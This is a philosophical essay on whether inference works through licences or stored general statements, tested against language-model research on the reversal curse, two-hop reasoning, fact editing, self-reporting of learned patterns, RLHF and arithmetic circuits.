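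Sellars's argument is convincing against a missing premise that merely records what always happens, but less so against one about natural necessity, such as "it is a law that rain wets streets". Someone who thinks that laws are a special kind of fact can supply this premise and avoid the difficulty about the pocketful of coins. Sellars would reply that talk of necessity also expresses a rule of inference, but this is the point at issue. His claim about meaning is even harder to accept for every material rule, because two people may disagree about whether a covered street gets wet in the rain without meaning different things by "rain".

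### Testing, deriving and grounding a law

Scientists test laws and sometimes refute them, which seems impossible if a law is a licence, because a licence can be useful or harmful but not false. A black swan, for example, seems to show that "All swans are white" is false. *Popperians Bayesians and Ramseyians*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies on Ramsey's behalf that someone with this rule predicts that the next swan will be white, and a black swan makes that prediction false. After enough false predictions, the person stops trusting the rule and replaces it.

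This accounts for what scientists do, though it can seem like a roundabout way of calling the rule false. The distinction is useful in some cases. Newton's law of gravitation gives slightly wrong results for the orbit of Mercury, so it is false as a statement about all bodies, but engineers still use it to plan spacecraft flights. On the licence view, they have kept the law as a permit to infer and learned where it isn't valid. Someone who thinks laws state facts can reply that Newton's law is safe to use because it is approximately true, so the example doesn't decide between the two views.

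A more difficult objection is that laws can be both premises and conclusions of arguments. From "all whales are mammals" and "all mammals breathe air", it follows that all whales breathe air, and it is unclear how this could follow if the first two are licences. The reply is that licences can form a chain. Anyone who may go from "whale" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "breathes air" may also go from "whale" to "breathes air".

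Chains don't cover arguments like this one: "If this theory is right, all gases expand equally when heated. But they don't all expand equally. So the theory is wrong." The speaker never adopts the generalisation about gases, but mentions it first in an "if" sentence and then to deny it. In the 1960s Peter Geach raised a similar difficulty for philosophers who thought that calling something good expresses an attitude to it rather than describing it. A sentence seems to mean the same whether we assert it or only suppose it, so its meaning can't consist in what we do when we assert it.

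Ramsey saw this problem and claimed that, outside mathematics, we never really treat open generalisations as parts of larger true-or-false statements. In his view, when scientists seem to weigh whether a law is true or false, they are choosing between having the law, not having it and having a contrary law instead. His account fits the argument about gases fairly well. Adopting the theory licenses us to expect equal expansion, this licence leads to false predictions, and so we should reject the theory. But his account fits poorly with a sentence such as "Either all swans are white or the guidebook is wrong", which people can understand and use without adopting or rejecting any rule about swans.

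Ramsey's claim that open generalisations are never propositions therefore seems too strong. The licence view needs only that people often use them as rules. A zoologist can use a generalisation about whales as a premise when arguing about their classification, and a sailor who sees a whale and expects it to come up for air can use the same generalisation as a rule. Carroll's regress requires only that something serves as a rule in every argument.

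A last objection is that inference licences seem to depend on facts for their validity. A railway ticket is valid because the company that runs the train issued it, but nobody issues the right to infer "this is poisonous" from "this is arsenic". That inference seems to be good because arsenic really is poisonous.

Ramsey imagined that everybody had always believed, for no reason, that strawberries cause stomach-ache, and so nobody had ever eaten one. Read as plain statements about what happens, their beliefs would all be true, because nobody would have eaten strawberries without pain. To the question of whether it is still a fact that they would have had no pain if they had eaten strawberries, Ramsey answered, "No, it is not a fact; it is a consequence of my rule." The fact is that people like Ramsey have eaten strawberries without pain. He thought the abstainers were at fault for not experimenting.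 He added that, with long enough investigation, we expect everyone to arrive at the same system of rules, an idea he took from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

Ramsey treated undiscovered laws similarly. For example, he took the claim that some unknown law connects a person's characteristics with their chromosomes to mean that there are particular facts that would lead us to adopt a certain rule if we knew them. It also meant that the rule wouldn't mislead us within the range of our possible experience. The claim seems to describe a truth waiting to be found, but the facts his account relies on are all about particular cases.

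Critics also accused Ramsey of circularity, because he explained causal laws by habits, and a habit is itself a causal pattern in behaviour. He answered that this is equally true of any belief, since to believe something is partly to act on it. His own habits are also regularities in the world, and he could adopt a rule about them too.

Those who believe in real causal powers will object that the strawberries were harmless all along and that an experiment would only have revealed it. They may be right, but their point concerns what makes a licence reliable, and the licence view is mainly about how people reason. If the abstainers learned that strawberries are harmless, they would still need to be ready to use that fact when somebody offered them a bowl. A fact can justify a licence without being a premise in the reasoning that the licence allows.

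### Four marks of a licence

Suppose one person has stored the statement "all whales are mammals", and another has only a licence to go from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal". They will agree about every whale they meet, but should differ in four ways. No single difference proves whether a person has the statement or the licence, because people who know a general statement often fail to draw its consequences.

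1. A licence runs in one direction. From the stored statement and the news that some animal isn't a mammal, a person can infer that it isn't a whale. The licence starts only from whales, so the inference back would take a second licence. In the same way, one statement that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal serves for questions about either, but a readiness to go from Portugal to Lisbon need not come with a readiness to go from Lisbon to Portugal.
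2. A licence can't be combined with other statements as a premise. Someone with the stored statement can add that all mammals breathe air and conclude, without thinking of any particular whale, that all whales do. Someone with two licences can take one step after the other when a whale turns up, but until then has nothing to combine.
3. A licence need not be reportable. Ramsey thought that a chicken that has learned to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar has a belief about it, though the chicken can't put anything into words. People are often in a similar position with their own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ryle's example of a sailor who toils in a storm voluntarily but reluctantly. A speaker may know perfectly well how to use both words and still be unable to explain how both can be true of him.
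4. A licence is bound to its subject matter. To apply the stored statement, a person needs a general ability to apply any statement of the form "all Fs are Gs", and this ability works equally well for whales, metals and made-up words. The licence about whales requires no such ability, and having it gives no help with metals.

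## Direction, combination and report: testing language models for licences

A person with a licence should differ from a person with a stored statement in direction, combination, report and subject matter. Researchers can look for the same differences in language models. They can teach a model invented facts so that they know exactly which steps it has practised.

### From A to B but not back

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models, which means training them further, on statements about invented celebrities. Some statements put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each group had 30 facts in 30 phrasings. A third group appeared in both orders, which gave the models a chance to learn that such facts are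 reversible. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, then answered new questions as follows:

| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Bigger models, more facts and more phrasings didn't help.

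Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4, then one of the best models, about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained.

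GPT-3 models of every size reversed the statement almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so they could handle the logic. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was nearly perfect with the whole set of celebrities in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it scored close to zero when choosing between four names, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce.

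The first mark of a licence predicts this asymmetry, but so does one kind of stored observation. People store the alphabet as a sequence and find it hard to recite backwards. A model that stored a trace of each sentence and retrieved it by its opening words would fail in the same way. The results therefore count mainly against the view that the model stores statements it can consult from either end.

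They also concern only one kind of reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". "Whales are mammals" doesn't imply that mammals are whales. The experiments used descriptions that fit exactly one person and didn't test the step from "not a mammal" to "not a whale".

### Remedies for the reversal curse

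Berglund and colleagues suggest that gradient descent adjusts a model for the prediction it is being trained on, without accounting for later uses of the same fact. When the training text contains "A is B", the loss depends on how well the model predicts B after A, so the update changes what the model does with A. The update need not help the model produce A when it is later given B.

If so, changing what the model has to predict should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0 per cent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved reversal by training models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

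Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such remedies change inside a model. Models trained with two methods that hide words and have the model restore them scored 86.4 and 45.0 per cent on reversing facts about invented celebrities. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name, so that the model never had to predict it from the description. The model's internal activity for a fact also stayed far from its activity for the same fact reversed. Given the difference in activity between two facts, a linear classifier could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores two entries, one for each direction, though they can't exclude a more complicated link between them. On this evidence, the remedy gives the model a second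 licence, and the first still works in only one direction.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to overcome the curse without training on the reverse direction. They added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and proved that this can be enough for a one-layer transformer to infer the reverse direction.

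A simplified case with one married couple shows why. Let the weights be a table of scores, where training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a score of 1 for answering Bob to a question about Alice. The identity statements require a score of 1 for answering Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob. Nothing fixes x, the score for answering Alice to a question about Bob:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
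|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

Training such a network favours tables with a small nuclear norm. For a table with rows (p, q) and (r, s), the norm is √(p² + q² + r² + s² + 2|ps − qr|). Here the norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1, so training raises x and creates a link from Bob back to Alice. Without the identity statements, the top-left and bottom-right entries can be 0. The norm is then 1 + x, which is smallest when x is 0.

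The table also shows a weakness, which is that both answers score 1 when the question is about Bob, so only the word "wife" can distinguish them. A language model with 1 billion weights did at first learn to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. It eventually got about half the reversals right, compared with none without the added statements. But "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work in this model, and Ma and colleagues had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. That statement adds nothing logically, but it gives the model practice at answering "Alice" to a question about a wife. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when names were single tokens and about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. If the model had a general rule for reversing marriages, the length of the names shouldn't matter so much.

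*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) instead conjectures that the curse arises because a model represents the same person in one way when reading the name and in another when predicting it, and also entangles its representations of different people. This resembles Davies's complaint that networks have no common feature for "coffee". Designs that force the representations to agree can overcome the curse, but they rely on researchers specifying where the concepts are.

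### Reversal in newer models

The newer models in these studies still do worse in reverse, though they no longer fail completely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where they did equally well on both.

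Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the reverse facts but can't always recall them. But the multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. A model that can only go from Oasis to the Boardwalk can try each option in that direction and choose the one that fits.

Models that reason in writing can supply the options themselves. In the models Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, with especially large gains on reverse questions. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this with newly learned facts. The model proposed names and checked them. It did much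 better than chance, but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt, because its checks were unreliable.

### Two facts without the middle step

The second mark is that a reasoner can use two licences in turn but can't combine them as premises. A model that joins two facts about a particular case may therefore have only licences, though models often fail even to join the facts.

Suppose a model has learned separately that Alice's husband is Bob and that Bob works in San Francisco. "Where does Alice's husband work?" is then a two-hop question, with Bob as the bridge, and the model must answer it without writing out any steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models often get such questions wrong even though they have learned both facts. In some cases the early layers correctly retrieve the bridge, but the later layers don't use it.

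The failure is easier to see in small networks. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a test, designed by Boshi Wang and colleagues in 2024, with two separate sets of people and places. The network learns individual facts about both sets but practises two-hop questions only on the first. Wang and colleagues found that after very long training a transformer could answer new two-hop questions about the first set, but not about the second. It kept facts for the first hop in its early layers and facts for the second hop in its later layers, and nothing in training had led it to put the second set's facts in the later layers. Such a network may be able to use the fact that Bob works in San Francisco to answer a question about Bob, but not one about Alice's husband.

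In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on two-hop questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two designs that run the same layers repeatedly answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built a network that feeds the bridge it has found back in as if it were a new input word. Two of three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, although the network could still recall both facts.

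So two licences are not always enough, because the first step may end in a representation from which the second can't start. Large models trained on ordinary text can do better. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B was given example pairs of items linked by an unmentioned third item and had to complete a new pair. It did well after 20 examples, and its internal activity suggested that it worked out the unmentioned item first. But correct answers alone don't show that a model took two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that a model may instead have stored the combined relation, which would be a single licence from Alice to San Francisco.

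A model that combined general statements without any particular case would be better evidence against licences. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models could do this with nonsense words, for example by inferring "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Models fine-tuned on such statements did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble familiar word patterns. They did much better with the statements in the prompt. The models thus seem able to use a general statement as a premise when it is in the prompt, but much less able to when they have only learned it in fine-tuning.

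### Editing a fact and its consequences

Editing a model offers another test of combination. Suppose an engineer changes a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model works out the country from the city, it will also place the tower in Italy. If it has a separate licence from the tower to France, it will still answer "France".

After Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it described a person at the tower walking past the Brandenburg Gate, which suggests that some consequences of an edit do follow. But Berglund and colleagues note that Meng's method does not work in both directions, so changing where the model places the tower need not change what it gives as a landmark of Rome. In 2024 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods on about 5,000 edits and found that they generally failed to change related facts consistently.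 Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. These failures fit a model made of separate licences, but the editing methods could also have caused them, since they may only have added exceptions.

### Models that state what they have learned

The third mark of a licence is that a model can have one without being able to report it. A model that can't state a generalisation may therefore have learned it as either a licence or a rule. But if the model can state the generalisation after seeing only instances of it, that counts against the view that it has learned only licences.

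In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that gave evidence for a fact but never stated it. One set of documents gave distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. Without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, a model could then state that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Others, trained on pairs of numbers x and f(x), could write a definition of the function f and calculate its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

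Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar for behaviour in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to make risky economic choices or to write insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. The models could then describe it, and one reported that its code was insecure.

The function f(x) = 3x + 2 shows why this is a problem for a pure licence view. Licences to go from 4 to 14 and from 5 to 17 are enough to give the function's values, but not its formula. A model that can also state the formula and work backwards from 14 to 4 has learned something with several uses, unlike the rat's aversion in Evans's example. Working backwards also contrasts with the reversal curse. A model can calculate an inverse from the formula, but it can't calculate Uriah Hawthorne's name from a description of him.

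A defender of licences can reply that the model may have derived its report from its own habits. It could work out what it would answer for a few values of x and then describe the pattern, much as Ryle's villager could draw a map by imagining the walk to church. *Looking Inward* (2024) gives this some support. Models learned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data, and when researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. If models report in this way, the habit explains the report, and the general statement plays no part in producing the ordinary answers.

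The model may not have needed a general statement to produce the Paris result either. Training may have made its representation of the code similar to its representation of Paris, so that it could take every step from the code that it could already take from Paris. This would explain how it could answer further questions immediately, even though two-hop questions are often hard.

These experiments are less of a problem for Ramsey's version of the licence view, because he held that believing a generalisation consists partly in saying it. They are a serious problem for a stricter version, on which learning from instances gives a model only a readiness to produce more instances. One could test the defender's explanation by disrupting the model's ability to state the formula and checking whether it still gives the right values.

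### Steps tied to their subject matter

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed the fourth mark into a theory of how networks compute. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), he calls a step content-specific if it leads to true or probably true results only because of what the particular representations involved are about. Going directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is an example. The step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" isn't content-specific, because it would work equally well for robins. When steps are content-specific, knowing how to treat one input is little help with another, so learning to infer that dogs bark doesn't help a system work out what to infer about parrots.

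Shea argues that a basic deep network, one without a separate memory, consists largely of content-specific steps. Training adjusts the same weights to produce many different responses, and knowing which images show trains does little to help recognise cherries. A study appeared to confirm this in an image network, whose layers turned particular arrangements of edges into particular shapes. Shea treats the question as empirical and mentions some transformer components that seem more general, such as those that track which words refer to the same thing.

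The addition network is a clearer exception, because it processes every pair of numbers in the same way. Shea's argument depends on a task's cases having little in common, so it gives good reason to expect content-specific steps for celebrities and capital cities, but not for sums.

Shea thinks that a network needs procedures that work the same way whatever they are applied to if it is to do general-purpose reasoning. He also recommends an explicit memory, which stores each item separately and can grow. A general procedure can work on anything retrieved from such a memory, whereas information in the weights is available only when an input triggers the right step. His main example is the differentiable neural computer, which Alex Graves and colleagues built in 2016. This network has a memory that it can write to and read from. It compares a new situation with every stored one by the same calculation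 of similarity, which is a general procedure for using stored observations. Searching the memory takes longer as the memory grows.

### Whether written reasoning is enough

When Shea's paper appeared, language models did not routinely write out their reasoning before answering. A written chain of reasoning looks much like the explicit memory he wanted, since the model can add to it and reread any part of it. The results from tests with facts in the prompt suggest that large models also have fairly general procedures for using such text.

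Chaudhry and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then trained it to recall relevant facts in writing and reason from them, rewarding correct answers. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The improvement carried over to a second set of facts, which the model had learned but had never practised reasoning about. Adding ready-made inferences to the training data for the first set brought no such improvement on the second. We would expect this transfer if the model had learned a general procedure rather than a collection of content-specific steps.

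Strict reversals remained difficult, and Shea's distinction helps to explain why. Once the model has written a fact down, it can reverse it or combine it with others. But it must first recall the fact from its weights, starting from whatever the question mentions. If the question gives a description and the model has learned only the step from the name to the description, it can only guess the name. Written reasoning therefore seems to supply general procedures for facts the model has already recalled, while recall itself stays tied to particular contents and directions.

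Language models may not need to write out their reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that models reason mainly in their hidden states. It cites evidence that these states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant reasoning. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights answered two-hop questions about as well using a method that reasons internally as it did using written steps. Neither result conflicts with Shea's view, which requires explicit representations but not sentences.

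Even with the facts in the prompt, models' inferences may still depend partly on subject matter. In Lampinen and colleagues' reversal tests, the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", than for the invented celebrities. The researchers suggest that nonsense words may interfere with reasoning over a long prompt. A procedure wholly independent of content should handle "glon" as easily as a celebrity's name.

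## Being disposed to infer and being entitled to

Tests of direction and combination measure what a language model is disposed to infer. A licence, strictly speaking, is a permission, and what someone is permitted to do can differ from what they do. For example, a pharmacist can hand over the wrong pills despite having a licence, or someone can hand over the right pills without one. Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction applies to a trained network, or whether the network only tends to produce one state after another.

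### Why a tendency is not a permission

The argument that networks have no licences is short:

1. To describe a network's dispositions is to say what it will do.
2. To describe its licences would be to say what it may do.
3. What something will do never settles what it may do.
4. So no disposition is a licence.

The addition network shows why the third step is plausible. If it answers 14 for 55 + 71, then it is disposed to give 14 for that pair. A complete list of its dispositions would include its right and wrong answers without marking which were which. Brandom made the same complaint about dispositional accounts of norms in general. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, quote him as saying that such accounts may leave no room for the difference between "what is done and what is correct or ought to be done".

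But the argument shows only that a disposition isn't a licence by itself. A banknote is money because of where it came from and how people treat it, so a physically identical forgery isn't money. A network's disposition might become a licence in a similar way. If so, two networks with identical weights could differ in what they are entitled to infer, and ablation or patching wouldn't reveal the difference.

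### Reliable habits

Ramsey judged habits of inference by their reliability. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he considered someone who habitually infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. If 80 per cent of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the best habit is to be 80 per cent sure each time. The further a habit's confidence is from the true proportion, the more we can criticise it. This standard is easy to apply to a network, because researchers can count how often its steps lead to true conclusions.

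But the proportion depends on which toadstools we count. Suppose that 90 per cent of the yellow toadstools in one wood are unwholesome, but only 30 per cent of those in the whole country. Being 90 per cent sure that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is then a good habit in the wood but a bad one elsewhere, and the habit itself doesn't determine which range matters. Similarly, a language model's habit may be reliable for the sentences in its training text but not for the questions people ask it. Reliability also doesn't seem to be enough for entitlement, since a good thermometer is very reliable but isn't entitled to its readings.

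### What training selects for

A heart with a leaking valve pumps badly, but pumping is still its function, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. In 1984 Ruth Millikan used histories of this kind to explain how a representation can be false. Unlike a bare disposition, a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet.

Training gives a network a somewhat similar history. Gradient descent built up the addition network's waves because they raised the scores of right answers, so one could say that their function is to produce right answers, and that they would be malfunctioning if damage made the network answer 14 for 55 + 71. Arai and Tsugawa see serious difficulties in applying evolutionary accounts of norms to language models, which have no evolutionary history. These difficulties may not rule out such an account. The theory requires a mechanism to exist because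 of its past effects, and training can meet that requirement without offspring or rivals.

It is harder to say what selection favoured. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, repeats Hilary Kornblith's example of a frog that snaps at rolling birdshot as if it were a fly, and never learns not to. If selection favoured catching flies, the frog is making a mistake. But if nearly every small, dark, moving thing its ancestors met was a fly, we could equally say that selection favoured snapping at small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog is making no mistake. A language model's training favours whatever lowers the loss, which means predicting the training text whether or not it is true.

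Even if the mechanism's function were clear, we would know only what it is for the mechanism to work well. Boghossian points out that we can call a person's digestion good or bad without holding them directly responsible for it.

### Training by people who know the rules

Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour shows a pattern because trainers have strengthened the tendencies that fit it and extinguished those that don't, not because anyone producing the behaviour intends the pattern.

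Sellars distinguished rules about what people ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock can't obey a rule, but it ought to strike on the hour, so its owner has a reason to repair it if it doesn't. In the same way, parents who know that "it's raining" supports "the streets will be wet" correct a child who concludes that the streets will be dry. The child comes to conform to the rule without first understanding it. This avoids a regress in which people could learn a rule only by following another one.

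Language models get something close to this kind of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with their choices. Its loss for a pair of answers is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the other. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards the human ranking. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

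On Sellars's account, though, the norm seems to belong to the trainers. A clockmaker may follow a rule in making a clock strike on the hour, but this doesn't entitle the clock to strike. Sellars could reply that children, unlike clocks, grow up to correct others and follow rules themselves. But then their entitlement depends on these later abilities, and training alone doesn't provide it. The account also needs a first trainer, who had no rule-follower to learn from. Gauker (2025) adds that Sellars doesn't clearly explain the moves and transitions that his rules govern.

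### Keeping score

Brandom's account begins with how speakers treat each other. If Ann says that the thing in her bag is an apple, she undertakes a commitment. Ben can hold her to its consequences, such as that the thing is a fruit, and can object if she also says that it is a potato. He can also ask whether she is entitled to her claim. She is entitled to it if she has looked in the bag. If she only guessed, she lacks entitlement but remains committed to the claim until she withdraws it. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

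Brandom's distinction between commitment and entitlement helps with a problem for Ryle's metaphor, since a ticket permits a journey without requiring it. Brandom holds that some inferences pass on commitment, so anyone committed to "this is an apple" is also committed to "this is a fruit". Others pass on only entitlement. Someone who strikes a dry match is entitled to conclude that it will light, but can wait and see without contradicting anything they have said.

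On this account, Ann can be wrong even if she is strongly disposed to say what she said, because her own dispositions don't determine the score. But people can also keep score badly. If the correct inference is whichever one the community accepts, a community that agrees can't be mistaken. If it is the one the community ought to accept, the account explains one norm by another. Brandom tries to avoid the first result by distinguishing people's attitudes to a claim from the status it really has. He is also wary of reducing norms to natural facts, so his detailed account of how entitlement works doesn't reduce it to dispositions.

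### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Other philosophers look to the reasoner for what is missing. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", though he doesn't infer the second from the first. Under Boghossian's proposed Taking Condition, a person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this.

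Taking the premises to support the conclusion might mean also believing that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But using this belief as an extra premise would restart Carroll's regress. It could stay in the background instead, but a background belief seems to be one that the conclusion isn't based on, so the account would rely on the idea of basing one belief on another, which it was meant to explain.

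Boghossian later separated the problem of acquiring a taking from the problem of using it. If people acquired every taking by inference, each of those inferences would need its own taking, so he holds that the simplest takings come from intuition. Applying a general taking to a particular case also seems to require an inference. He replies that a tennis player can intend to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left, and act on this without inferring anything. The tennis example is convincing, but it makes the condition less demanding. If a general state can guide a step without serving as a premise, it is less obvious why a trained network couldn't have one.

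Boghossian excludes machines for another reason. He is interested in inferences for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and he says we hold at most a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning. The word "inference" may still be useful for what machines and animals do, but in his view it then refers to something else.

Others reject or weaken the taking condition. According to *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, a person can infer without representing that the premises support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that a thinker implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion if rules built into their mental architecture guide the step from one sentence-like representation to another. A machine could perhaps meet this condition, but it is uncertain whether a language model's lists of numbers are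 enough like sentences. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test, that a theory of inference should explain why it is odd to say "It's raining, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The test is based on Moore's paradox, the similar oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it".

### Whether language models play the game

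Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's theory suits language models well. They think a model goes from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" by material inference, without a hidden premise about all apples. Their main reason is that nobody programs rules of logic into a model, which learns its inferences from text. But that doesn't establish how the model makes the inference. Nobody programmed the addition network's waves either, yet training produced a procedure that works for every pair of numbers.

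Arai and Tsugawa also treat people's negative ratings of a model's answers as sanctions, which they say help establish what the model ought to say. They respond to Brandom's complaint about dispositions by distinguishing two points of view. Participants in a practice see norms that they follow, while an outside observer sees only dispositions. This distinction helps explain how norms could exist in a physical world, but it assumes that a model is a participant. They acknowledge that Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings and leave open whether models qualify.

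Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses the same theory to deny that models take part. On this view, only the person in an exchange with a model decides what is correct and is accountable for the result. The model's output is a candidate move that has no standing until somebody takes it up. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to accountability in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself.

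Fenoglio claims that greater ability would make no difference. Even models that accurately describe their own learned behaviour don't qualify, because participants must hold a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction them. No behavioural test can detect such a position. The claim is consistent, but it therefore gives no information about what form a network's knowledge takes. Companies can make binding promises because the law treats them as able to, not because their internal workings have changed. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of this kind.

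### A model that learned about rainbow-coloured apples

Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in a model's training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably learn to go from "this is an apple" to "it is rainbow-coloured". Suppose that it usually does this, but once, by chance, answers "red", and that the apple in question is red. The accounts disagree about which answer is the error:

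| Account | "Rainbow-coloured" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions alone | No error | No error |
| Ramsey's reliability | Error, from a bad habit | No error |
| Function of predicting the training text | No error | Error |
| Sellars, if the trainers know that apples are red | Error | No error |
| Brandom, if the model counts as a speaker | Error | Correct, but the model isn't entitled to it |
| Fenoglio | Wrong, but not the model's mistake | Right, but only by people's standards |
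| Boghossian | False, but not a bad inference | True, but not a good inference |

The verdict based on function looks absurd, since it counts the false answer as correct and the true one as a malfunction. A defender could avoid this by considering other fruits too. If one mechanism in the model gives the colours of all fruits, and training developed it mainly on true sentences about lemons, plums and cherries, its function might be to give fruits their true colours. "Rainbow-coloured" would then be an error caused by the altered sentences. But if the model has a separate link from apples to their colour, trained only on the altered sentences, this defence fails. So on this account, whether the model has made an error can depend on whether it has learned a single rule or many separate steps.

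## Arithmetic in language models: many narrow conditionals

Language models learn arithmetic incidentally, from sums scattered through ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models and concluded that they learn many narrow conditionals, such as "if the result is between 150 and 180, raise the scores of those numbers". Each conditional favours a whole set of answers, and the right answer gets the highest score because many conditionals favour it at once. On this account, the models neither learn a single rule for adding, as the small network trained on modular addition did, nor memorise the sums they meet.

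### Locating the arithmetic

The four models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none specially trained on arithmetic. The researchers used questions such as "226 − 68 =", with whole numbers up to 300 and any of the four basic operations. They kept only questions whose numbers and answer were single tokens, so a model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

Activation patching on questions that a model answered correctly showed which of its components mattered. In Llama3-8B, the first MLP adds numerical information to the vector at each number's position. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. A linear probe could reliably find the answer only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

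To check this circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activity. They divided the score of the right answer by the highest score of any answer, which gives 1 if the right answer wins, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the result with every component averaged. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. This doesn't mean that it got 96 per cent of the answers right. If "nothing" gave 0.2, for example, a faithfulness of 0.96 would mean a ratio of 0.968 for the circuit, and any ratio below 1 means that another answer scored higher.

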